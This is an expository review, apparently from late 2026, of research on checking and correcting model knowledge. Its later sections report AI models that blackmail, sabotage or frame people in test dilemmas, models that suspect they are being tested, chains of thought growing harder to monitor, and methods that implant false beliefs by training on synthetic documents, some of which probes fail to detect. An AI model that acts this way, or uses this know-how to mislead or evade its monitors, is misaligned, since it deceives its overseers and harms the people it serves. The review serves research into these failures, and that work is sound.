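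Popordanoska and colleagues propose letting the person choose the examples a classifier learns from. The program summarises the classifier's behaviour across the whole dataset as ten clusters, each with a typical point and a predicted label. The person looks for a cluster where the classifier goes wrong and supplies an example from it. In their test, the classifier learned faster from these examples than from points it was uncertain about or points chosen at random.

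The test used a simulated person who knew where the errors were. In the best case, it chose the cluster with the most misclassified points. Even in the worst case, where it chose a cluster at random, it picked a misclassified point from that cluster whenever one was available. A real reviewer would have to find that point without knowing the classifier's mistakes in advance. Ten clusters are also too few to show 25 red patches separately, so the summary could hide some of the errors it should reveal. Popordanoska and colleagues acknowledge that a summary may be too rough and that people may misread it.

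Researchers studying revision often simulate the reviewer, as in the work by Satriani and colleagues and the Sudoku tests of *Neural Concept Binder*. Even in tests of faulty feedback, a program usually makes the mistakes. Such experiments can show what a correction does once somebody has made it, but not how often people would make it. The dermatologists' corrections had less effect than the automated ones in earlier work.

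### Experts who disagree with the reference standard

In the experiment by Furby and colleagues, the experts matched the dataset's diagnosis for 88.3 percent of the melanomas but only 68.3 percent of the harmless growths. If a developer had used their answers as corrections, more than a fifth would have contradicted the dataset. The experts had a single photograph of each patient and no medical history, so they would probably do better in a clinic.

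Asking several experts helps if they make different mistakes. If each expert were right 78.3 percent of the time and their errors were independent, two experts would agree on about 66 percent of cases, and a majority of three would be right about 88 percent of the time. Real experts tend to find the same cases difficult, so a majority vote would probably help less than this, and it would not correct a mistake they all share.

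People may disagree even more about concepts than about diagnoses. Furby and colleagues cite an earlier study in which the concepts people identified in the same kind of material varied widely. Those concepts also worked less well in a bottleneck model than the ones the model had identified itself. Skirzyński and colleagues found that common datasets also contain wrong or subjective concept labels. A model that reproduces such labels perfectly will score well on agreement with human knowledge, even where that knowledge is wrong.

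### Comparing a model's confusions with a human hierarchy

A developer can compare a model with knowledge that people have already written down, instead of relying on one reviewer's judgement. In *Abstraction Alignment*, Boggust, Bang and colleagues (2025) do this with hierarchies, such as one that groups oaks and maples under "trees". If a model has learned the same groups as people, it should confuse an oak with a maple more often than with a motorcycle.

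For each picture, the method takes the probability that the model gives to every class and adds up the probabilities within each group. It then measures how much of the model's uncertainty disappears when one looks at groups instead of classes:

$$M=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(H_i^{\text{classes}}-H_i^{\text{groups}}\big),\qquad H=-\sum_v v\log_2 v$$

Here *N* is the number of pictures and *v* runs over the probabilities at one level. Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 60, 20 and 20 percent to three kinds of tree. Its uncertainty is 1.37 bits at the level of classes but zero at the level of groups, because all the probability falls on trees. If it assigns the same probabilities to three unrelated things, its uncertainty is 1.37 bits at both levels.

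Boggust and colleagues applied this method to a network that sorts small photographs into 100 classes. The network was confident about either the class or the group in almost half of cases, but these included only 18 percent of its mistakes. Most of its mistakes were therefore worse than confusing two similar things. Much of the network's uncertainty about people and trees was between classes in the same group, but this was not true for groups such as "medium mammals".

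A mismatch can also come from a flaw in the hierarchy. For one picture, the network divided its probability among "shark", "whale" and "dolphin". The hierarchy separates sharks from the other two because sharks are fish. If the network gave 60 percent to "shark" and 20 percent to each of the others, moving from single animals up to groups would remove only 0.40 of the 1.37 bits of uncertainty. But the three animals look alike in a picture 32 pixels wide, so a hierarchy based on appearance could reasonably group them together. The hierarchy also has two separate groups of vehicles, only because its designers gave every group five members.

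In another case study, which involved no model, four medical coding experts used the method to compare real hospital records with ICD-9, an international classification of diseases. They found that hospital staff had often used codes for "other" and "unspecified" conditions, even though coders should ask the doctor for details. This matched a known weakness of ICD-9 that the World Health Organization had already tried to fix in its successor, ICD-10. The study confirmed that the method can point to problems in a human hierarchy.

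The method can't find every wrong reason, because it depends on the model being uncertain. A network that classifies digits by the corner square with complete confidence would show no confusion to compare with the hierarchy. Boggust and colleagues also note that a hierarchy records formal knowledge and leaves out much of what individual doctors learn from experience.

### When the model is right and the person is wrong

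When a model and a person disagree, the usual process of inspection and correction treats the person as correct. In the Blackjack experiment, players made the correct move only 74.4 percent of the time without a model, while the better model was almost always right, so training it to agree with the players would have made it worse.

In *Editable XAI*, Chen, Bai and colleagues (2026) show how agreement and accuracy can move in opposite directions. They created a disagreement by training models on one part of a dataset and giving 43 participants a guideline based on another part. The tasks were to predict income, house prices and heart disease. One group could only read the model's rules, another could edit them by hand, and a third could also ask a program to improve their edits.

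| Group | Accuracy on the model's original data | Accuracy on data matching the guideline | Edits needed to turn the rules into the guideline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read only | 78.9 | 49.5 | 13.7 |
| Edited by hand | 59.8 | 71.4 | 3.1 |
| Edited with the program | 69.9 | 75.7 | 6.6 |

Editing by hand brought the rules much closer to the guideline but lowered accuracy on the original data by 19 points. Whether this was an improvement depends on whether the model will be used on data like the original data or like the guideline's. Chen and colleagues call the higher accuracy on the guideline's data "alignment", which makes sense here because they designed the guideline to represent what the user wants. A real user may not know which kind of data to expect.

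Most of the 14 people who edited by hand preferred rules that made sense to them over more accurate ones. Other participants deferred to the program, including one who stopped insisting that age mattered to house prices because the program kept rejecting it. Either way, the person and the model end up agreeing, so a measure of agreement can't show which of them changed or whether the change was justified.

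"Aligned with human knowledge" could mean that a model agrees with its reviewer, with an official standard or with evidence that people can check. Where such evidence exists, it should determine which answer is correct. A biopsy can show whether a mole was melanoma, and the odds of the game can show whether a Blackjack move was good. People still need their own knowledge to judge the model's reasons. For example, a person may know that a hospital tag that predicts the diagnosis perfectly at one hospital won't predict it at the next.

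When people disagree with a model's reasons, they should therefore test those reasons before correcting them. If a classifier uses a pattern that dermatologists don't recognise, they can check whether the pattern still predicts biopsy results for new patients, at other clinics and with other cameras. If it does, penalising the classifier for using it would remove useful information, and the dermatologists may learn from the pattern themselves.

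Some disagreements can't be settled by such a test. One of the medical coders wanted specific codes partly because insurers are more likely to pay for them, while a researcher studying disease might want the same records sorted differently. A model can't match both standards when they conflict, so its developer has to say whose knowledge it should follow and for what purpose.

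## Evidence from language models

Doctors can list most of the signs a skin classifier should use because it answers only one question. A language model answers questions about nearly anything, so nobody can list all the concepts it should have. It can explain its answers in sentences, which are easier to read than an attribution map, but it produces these explanations in the same way as any other text. People also revise it differently, by editing single facts or training it on new text.

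Whether a language model's knowledge matches human knowledge depends on its facts and concepts, such as the year it gives for an event and which poems it classes as haikus, and not on its values or behaviour. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a fictional test in which a model wrote that its plan "could be considered blackmail" and then gave reasons for going ahead. Because the model had already identified the plan as possible blackmail, correcting its definition of the word would not have helped.

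### Correct definitions, wrong uses

An exam has only a few questions about a concept, but people take a good mark as evidence that the student understands it. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) asked when the same inference is sound for a language model. The inference is sound for people because they misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will define it wrongly and also write every haiku wrongly, so asking for a definition exposes the mistake.

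To make this precise, they describe an interpretation of a concept as a function *f* that gives 1 to every valid use of the concept and 0 to every invalid one. The correct interpretation is *f*\*, and $\mathcal F_h$ contains all the interpretations that people might hold. A *keystone* is a minimal set of questions *S* such that

$$f\in\mathcal F_h\ \text{ and }\ f(x)=f^*(x)\ \text{for every } x\in S\quad\Longrightarrow\quad f=f^*$$

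A person who answers the keystone correctly must therefore understand the concept. But a model's interpretation may lie outside $\mathcal F_h$, so the model can answer the keystone correctly and still misapply the concept. Mancoridis and colleagues call this *potemkin understanding*, after the fake villages. As with reasoning shortcuts, correct answers don't establish which meaning the model has learned.

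"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" reports tests of seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 percent of the time. After defining a concept correctly, they still misclassified about 28 percent of examples, and they failed 40 percent of the time to produce an example that met set conditions and 40 percent of the time to edit one as asked. The paper gives the classification figure as 0.55 because it doubles the error rate, so that guessing scores 1. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then correctly said that the word didn't rhyme.

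Mancoridis and colleagues also asked models to produce an example or non-example of a concept, then asked in a separate query whether it was an example of the concept. GPT-4o's answers conflicted about 32 percent of the time, compared with about 2 percent for the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. But DeepSeek-R1 failed 52 percent of the editing tasks, so a model can give consistent answers about a concept and still use it badly.

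The study's main weakness is that it measured no human error rate. Many people who can define the sunk cost fallacy would disagree with an expert about whether a particular Reddit post shows it. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes that they think no person who understood the concept would make, and the rhyme example is convincing. But without a human comparison, nobody can tell how many of the errors are of this kind and how many come from hard questions.

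A second, automated test has a similar problem. A model wrote new questions about a concept, answered them and graded the answers, and its grades differed from the expected ones about 31 percent of the time. The model had been told to make some answers slightly wrong. If it accidentally wrote a correct answer instead and graded it as correct, the test counted this as a failure of understanding, though the model may only have failed to follow the instruction.

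The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so these rates are weak evidence of how often the much stronger models of late 2026 misapply concepts they can define. The argument about keystones doesn't depend on the rates, though. A reviewer who gets a perfect definition from a model should also have it apply the concept, preferably to many cases like those it will be used for. A few extra questions may not be enough, since Mancoridis and colleagues found that adding correct classifications to the keystone made it only modestly better at predicting whether a model would answer further questions correctly.

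### Whether written reasoning reports what drove the answer

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. A reviewer can read it and object to a bad step, but this is useful only if the reasoning is both plausible and faithful to how the model reached its answer.

*Lie to Me* (2026) reviews several ways to measure the faithfulness of a model's written reasoning. In one, researchers cut the reasoning short, insert a mistake or paraphrase it, and then let the model answer. If the answer stays the same when most of the reasoning is gone, the model didn't need the removed text. An inserted mistake is harder to interpret, because a model that still answers correctly may have ignored the text or may have detected the mistake.

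A known-answer test is another way to check whether a model's written reasoning is faithful, meaning that it discloses what influenced the answer. Researchers add a hint to a question, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is B, and compare the model's answers with and without it. Suppose the hint changes the answer to B on 40 of 100 questions, and the written reasoning mentions the hint in 10 of those 40. Apart from random variation, the hint caused all 40 changes, so the reasoning left out a cause of the answer in 30 of them. According to *Lie to Me*, an earlier study found three reasoning models substantially more faithful than models without reasoning training. That study used one set of exam questions and only hints that appeal to a model's tendency to agree with the user. Other work in the review found that faithfulness depends on the task and the structure of the reasoning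 as well as on the model.

A model's written reasoning can be accurate but leave out something a reviewer needs. For example, a model recommending a supplier might correctly write that price and delivery time influenced its choice, but omit that it also favoured the supplier named in the user's email. Researchers therefore distinguish faithfulness from *monitorability*, which the British government's AI Security Institute defines as how well monitors can catch a system. The monitor is often another language model that reads the first one's reasoning and actions.

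Monitorability seems to be getting worse. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties monitorability depends on are weakening in the models the institute tests before release. In the technical report behind that post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they expected. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also notes OpenAI's report that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

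If a model needs to write down intermediate steps to reach an answer, some of the steps that matter must appear in the text. A model that can do the same work internally may write anything, and the text alone won't show whether it accurately describes how the model reached its answer. For structured problems, researchers can avoid this problem by translating the reasoning into symbols and computing the answer from those, but that doesn't work for open-ended questions.

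Lindsey's team is therefore putting more effort into monitoring a model's internal activations. This avoids relying on what the model writes, but it is again difficult to know what a direction in the activations means and whether the model uses it.

### How a fact edit works

A language model that gives a wrong answer may need only one fact changed. Researchers usually write a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Beyoncé", "latest album" and "Cowboy Carter". An edit takes a prompt *P* that corresponds to the subject and relation, such as "Beyoncé's latest album is", and changes the model's weights θ so that the new object becomes the likely continuation. The simplest method is a few steps of ordinary training that reduce

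$$-\log p_\theta(o_{\text{new}}\mid P)$$

*Locate-then-edit* methods first estimate which weights store a fact and then change only those. ROME, the best known, works much like the edit that made a skin classifier ignore coloured patches. Other methods train a second network to predict the change in the weights, and others keep the original weights and add a separate memory.

The formula involves one prompt, but a fact also affects the answers to other prompts. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a model edited to give 450°F instead of 350°F as the best temperature for baking cakes. Experimenters often implant falsehoods because a model that gives the false answer must have got it from the edit. The first four rows below are based on the paper's questions, and the last two show cases where an edit should have no effect or where its proper effect is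 unclear.

| Question | Before the edit | After a complete edit |
|---|---|---|
| What temperature is best for a cake? | 350°F | 450°F |
| Write a program for a smart oven | Cake setting of 350°F | Cake setting of 450°F |
| What safety rules does a commercial bakery need? | Rules suited to 350°F ovens | Rules suited to hotter ovens |
| What does a bakery spend on oven maintenance? | Some estimate | A higher estimate, if heat wears out ovens |
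| At what temperature does water boil at sea level? | 212°F | 212°F |
| How long does a cake take to bake? | About half an hour | Unclear |

Some of the consequences are numerical. An oven loses heat through its walls roughly in proportion to the difference between its temperature and the room's. In a 70°F kitchen, raising the oven's temperature from 350°F to 450°F would increase that difference from 280 to 380 degrees, so an estimate of the heat a bakery loses this way should rise by about 36 percent.

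The last row has no correct answer. Perhaps cakes bake faster in the hotter oven, or perhaps people in such a world use a batter that needs the same time. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, call this the problem of many possible worlds. If a model learns that Obama and Trudeau are compatriots, it is unclear whether it should conclude that both are American, that both are Canadian, or something else. Philosophers have argued for decades about how a rational person should revise beliefs in such cases. So for many edits, people can't supply a complete reference standard, even if they agree on the edited fact.

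The editing program also receives no source or evidence for an edit, only the prompt and the new answer. A person who heard that the Space Needle was in London would ask who said so, and might decide that the speaker was joking or meant a different building.

### A test with exact answers

To find out how far edits spread, Hase and colleagues built an artificial world in which they could calculate the right consequences. They generated sentences about 100,000 facts, based on the database Wikidata, and trained a small language model on them from scratch. Some facts made others more likely. For example, where a person studied affected their probable occupation. A second, statistical model then calculated what a rational reader of the same sentences should conclude after an edit:

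$$p(\text{job}\mid\text{person})=\sum_{\text{school}}p(\text{job}\mid\text{school})\;p(\text{school}\mid\text{person})$$

One test edited a language model so that a woman named Grace Stone Coates had studied at San Salvador University. Suppose the edited model assigns this a probability of 95 percent, and 60 percent of the people in the training text who studied there are politicians. The model should then assign a probability of at least 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.57 to Coates being a politician. In the actual test, the model's most likely occupation for Coates should have changed from Hollywood producer to politician, but it did not.

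| What the researchers checked | Correct before the edit | Correct after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| The edited fact | 90% | 100% |
| A related fact that should have changed | 97% | 1% |
| The same kind of fact as the edited one, about someone else | 91% | 90% |

These figures cover edits that should have changed the answer to a related question. The edit changed the output that the training objective targeted and almost nothing else. The edited model completed the new fact correctly, but it didn't even accept the sentence stating that the fact "is true".

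The 1 percent figure reflects a harsh standard. The formula ignores sentences in the training text about Coates's own occupation. That is right in the artificial world, because the occupation sentences were drawn according to the school. In the real world, someone who had often read that Coates was a producer could reasonably still believe it after learning that Coates had attended a different university. The language model was also tiny, with 83 million adjustable numbers, and had not properly learned words such as "not" and "or" even before the edit. A large model might do better.

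Hase and colleagues doubt that making models larger would be enough to solve the problem, because ordinary training never requires a model to revise its beliefs. It teaches the model to predict text from a fixed collection, and there is no obvious reason why a few more steps of similar training would make it revise them rationally. But they also cite evidence that models sometimes learn more from sources that have proved reliable, so models may have some ability to revise beliefs rationally.

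### Edits in realistic use

Editing corrects even the targeted fact less reliably than earlier papers suggested. Those papers typically reported success rates of about 96 percent. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) applied six editing methods to questions that Llama-2-7b-chat had answered wrongly, then had the edited models answer as they would in ordinary use. On average, the edited models answered 38.5 percent of the questions correctly.

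Most of the gap comes from how researchers had scored the answers. Under *teacher forcing*, the test program supplies the correct previous words at every step. If the answer is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and the model gets "Wilhelm" wrong, the program still puts in "Wilhelm" before the model predicts "Conrad". Many tests also cut the answer off at the length of the correct one, which hid later errors such as endless repetition of the name or a false statement. ROME's success rate on the newer Llama-3-8b was 95.4 percent when the test cut answers off, but only 47.8 percent when answers ran until the model ended them.

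A real owner would also make many edits over time. Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits in a row and checked all of them at the end. They also checked whether the model's answers to unrelated questions had stayed the same. The table gives percentages for Llama-2-7b-chat. The last two columns cover a subset of questions that all the tested models had got wrong, so comparisons with the first column are approximate.

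| Method | Correct after a single edit | Correct after 1,000 edits | Unrelated answers preserved after 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M (restricted training) | 61.1 | 53.1 | 7.2 |
| MEND (second network) | 33.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ROME (locate, then edit) | 58.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| MEMIT (locate, then edit) | 55.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| GRACE (added memory) | 1.2 | 1.5 | 100.0 |
| WISE (added memory) | 21.6 | 19.5 | 18.4 |

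FT-M kept about half of the corrections but destroyed nearly everything else, while GRACE preserved the model because it made hardly any corrections. Yang and colleagues report an average success rate of 9.3 percent across three language models for the methods other than FT-M, but that figure includes FT-M. Without it, the average is about 3 percent.

The damage began well before 1,000 edits. In a smaller test, MEMIT made 100 edits in five batches, and the first batch of corrections deteriorated as later batches were added. An owner who checked each correction right after making it would therefore overestimate how many still held. All three language models are small and date from 2023 and 2024, but the flaws in the scoring don't depend on the model.

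### Teaching a fact through documents

Slocum and colleagues compared fact edits made with AlphaEdit, a recent locate-then-edit method, with two alternatives. One was a system prompt written to be as convincing as possible. The other was *synthetic document finetuning*, which is much more laborious than fact editing. A language model writes articles, textbook passages and other documents that take the new fact for granted, and the model under revision trains on them. The researchers used 40,000 documents for each fact and mixed in as many ordinary web pages, because without them the model brought up the new fact in answers to unrelated questions.

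Researchers implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. The facts ranged from plausible recent events to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. To measure what they call *belief depth*, the researchers tested whether the model used the fact in related tasks, whether it stuck to the fact when challenged, and whether its activations resembled those for true statements.

AlphaEdit did poorly throughout. It often installed one aspect of a fact but left the model's other answers inconsistent with it. Prompting and training on documents both affected related tasks, including estimates several steps removed from the fact. To challenge the fact, the researchers told a model that its training had included something false and asked it to answer from first principles. They also had Claude 4 Sonnet argue against the fact over four turns. Under these challenges, the prompted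 models often stopped affirming the fact, while the models trained on documents usually kept affirming it, except for the most absurd claims.

More thinking didn't help Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, recover the truth, even when the researchers gave it up to about 1,200 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning and told it to look for contradictions. In one case it mentioned that people commonly bake cakes at 350°F and still settled on 450°F. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes a model will notice its own errors when asked to reflect, although stronger reasoning models may behave differently.

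The results on related tasks are probably somewhat inflated. The documents came from a detailed description of a world in which the fact was true, and that description included some of the fact's implications. A model might therefore have read about a consequence instead of working it out. The scoring also left out answers that didn't clearly favour either version, which could hide a model's confusion.

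The plausibility of the false fact made a large difference. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but correctly rejected the law when asked to find errors in a text that stated it. Whether the model "believes" the law therefore depends on which question one asks. This inconsistency may be less of a problem when the correction is true, because a true fact usually agrees with most of what the model has already learned. Results from training on falsehoods could therefore understate how well the method works for truths.

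The method can also implant falsehoods, which matters if the person making the correction is mistaken. To test whether an inspector could detect them, Slocum and colleagues put 20 false and 20 true facts into a smaller model and trained *probes*, simple classifiers that read its activations, to tell true statements from false ones. The probes identified most of the false facts, but they failed on every false event set after the model's original training data ended and on three of five plausible false events from before that date. An inspector using this kind of probe would mistake those falsehoods for knowledge. Even when a probe identifies a fact as false, the model may still believe it, because the probe may be detecting the unusual style of the synthetic documents.

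*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (November 2026), a successor to this work, presents a method intended to combine the depth of document training with the convenience of a prompt. During training, each synthetic document follows a block that contains its fact, so the model learns to treat whatever appears in that block as true. The method needs only about 200 to 500 documents per fact, compared with 10,000 for the comparison models. It works better than simply prompting the original model, but the model stops treating the fact as true under sustained argument. This may be an acceptable tradeoff for someone correcting a model, since a fact in the prompt is easy to withdraw if it turns out to be wrong.

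### Narrow training with wide effects

Changes to a model's behaviour can spread too far as well as not far enough. In 2025, OpenAI researchers reported in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that training a model on bad answers in a narrow area, such as insecure computer code, could make it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. They traced much of the effect to a direction in the model's activations associated with villainous characters. The model had evidently learned something like a role from examples that contained only bad code.

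How a model generalises from its training also depends on its earlier training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about how they should behave, then on identical examples of good behaviour. The models could end up with different values, depending on the documents. If every example shows a model refusing to help with a burglary, for instance, the examples fit both "obey the law" and "prevent harm". The model's earlier training may determine which principle it follows when a law is itself harmful, and checking the examples wouldn't reveal which one.

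### Teaching reasons for behaviour

Kutasov and colleagues studied how to stop Claude models from misbehaving in three fictional dilemmas, where a model could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option 22 percent of the time on average. The researchers tried training it on several kinds of examples.

| Training examples | Amount of text, in tokens | Misbehaviour in the tests |
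|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which the model behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which it also discusses its ethical reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma themselves | 3 million | about 1% |

The first set of examples showed exactly the right behaviour in situations very similar to the tests, but had little effect. Adding reasons helped far more. The advice examples, in which the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice, were the most efficient although they resembled the tests least. The model trained on them also did best on a broader automated audit. Training on cases like the tests had lowered the test figures without a matching improvement on separate audits.

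The experiment doesn't establish that the model learned the reasons, because the examples also differed in other ways. To produce the advice, Claude had rewritten each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that sets out how Claude should act and why. When the researchers left out this rewriting, misbehaviour rose to 19 percent, even though the model still trained on advice about ethical dilemmas. So the quality of the answers mattered a great deal, but the rewriting could have changed more than their reasoning. The "reasons" here are also the explanations a user sees. Better explanations came with better behaviour, but the experiment didn't test whether the explanations accurately describe what produces the behaviour.

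Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AI systems, which cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. Models that recalled the constitution better also tended to behave better, which suggests that they had learned more than how to recite it. But the models still gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what they themselves think, and this gap remained in Claude Opus 4.5, a later model.

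A model that does well on such tests may behave differently elsewhere. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that the measured rate of misalignment unexpectedly dropped to 0 percent when Anthropic ran its alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had been trained on dilemmas like those in the blackmail test, and Kutasov and colleagues found that it still misbehaved far more often than later models in situations unlike its training. Recent models also often suspect that they are being tested, so tests are weaker evidence of how they behave in ordinary use. In one UK AISI trial, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered this possibility in 96 percent of cases.

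### Conflicting evidence on how far such training carries

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a less encouraging result from training on documents. Documents about misaligned AI made a model behave worse in situations similar to those in the documents, but the effect mostly disappeared after the model was trained to reason. On more realistic tests of chat and agent behaviour, models trained on documents about aligned AI scored about the same as models trained on documents about misaligned AI.

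Kutasov and colleagues, by contrast, found that the benefits of their documents survived further training. The two results may be compatible. Anthropic's later training used tasks aimed at harmless behaviour, which would tend to reinforce what the documents had taught, whereas OpenAI's was aimed at reasoning. The documents and models also differed. A developer therefore can't assume that a correction will survive further training, and has to repeat the tests afterwards.

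Lindsey is fairly pessimistic about the overall record and wrote in December 2026 that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey works at the company that published *Teaching Claude Why* seven months earlier, and this judgement covers much more than one set of experiments. In that paper, Kutasov and colleagues agree that a correction can easily be too narrow, but add that some kinds of training do considerably better than others, at least on the older models they studied.

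Some more recent corrections have generalized well. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 search for ways to train away ten known failures, including deception and excessive agreement with users. The best methods also reduced the failures on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, in longer simulated conversations and in models up to 4.7 times larger. These methods outperformed those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. But the agents could improve their methods only because people had already identified each failure and built benchmarks to measure it.
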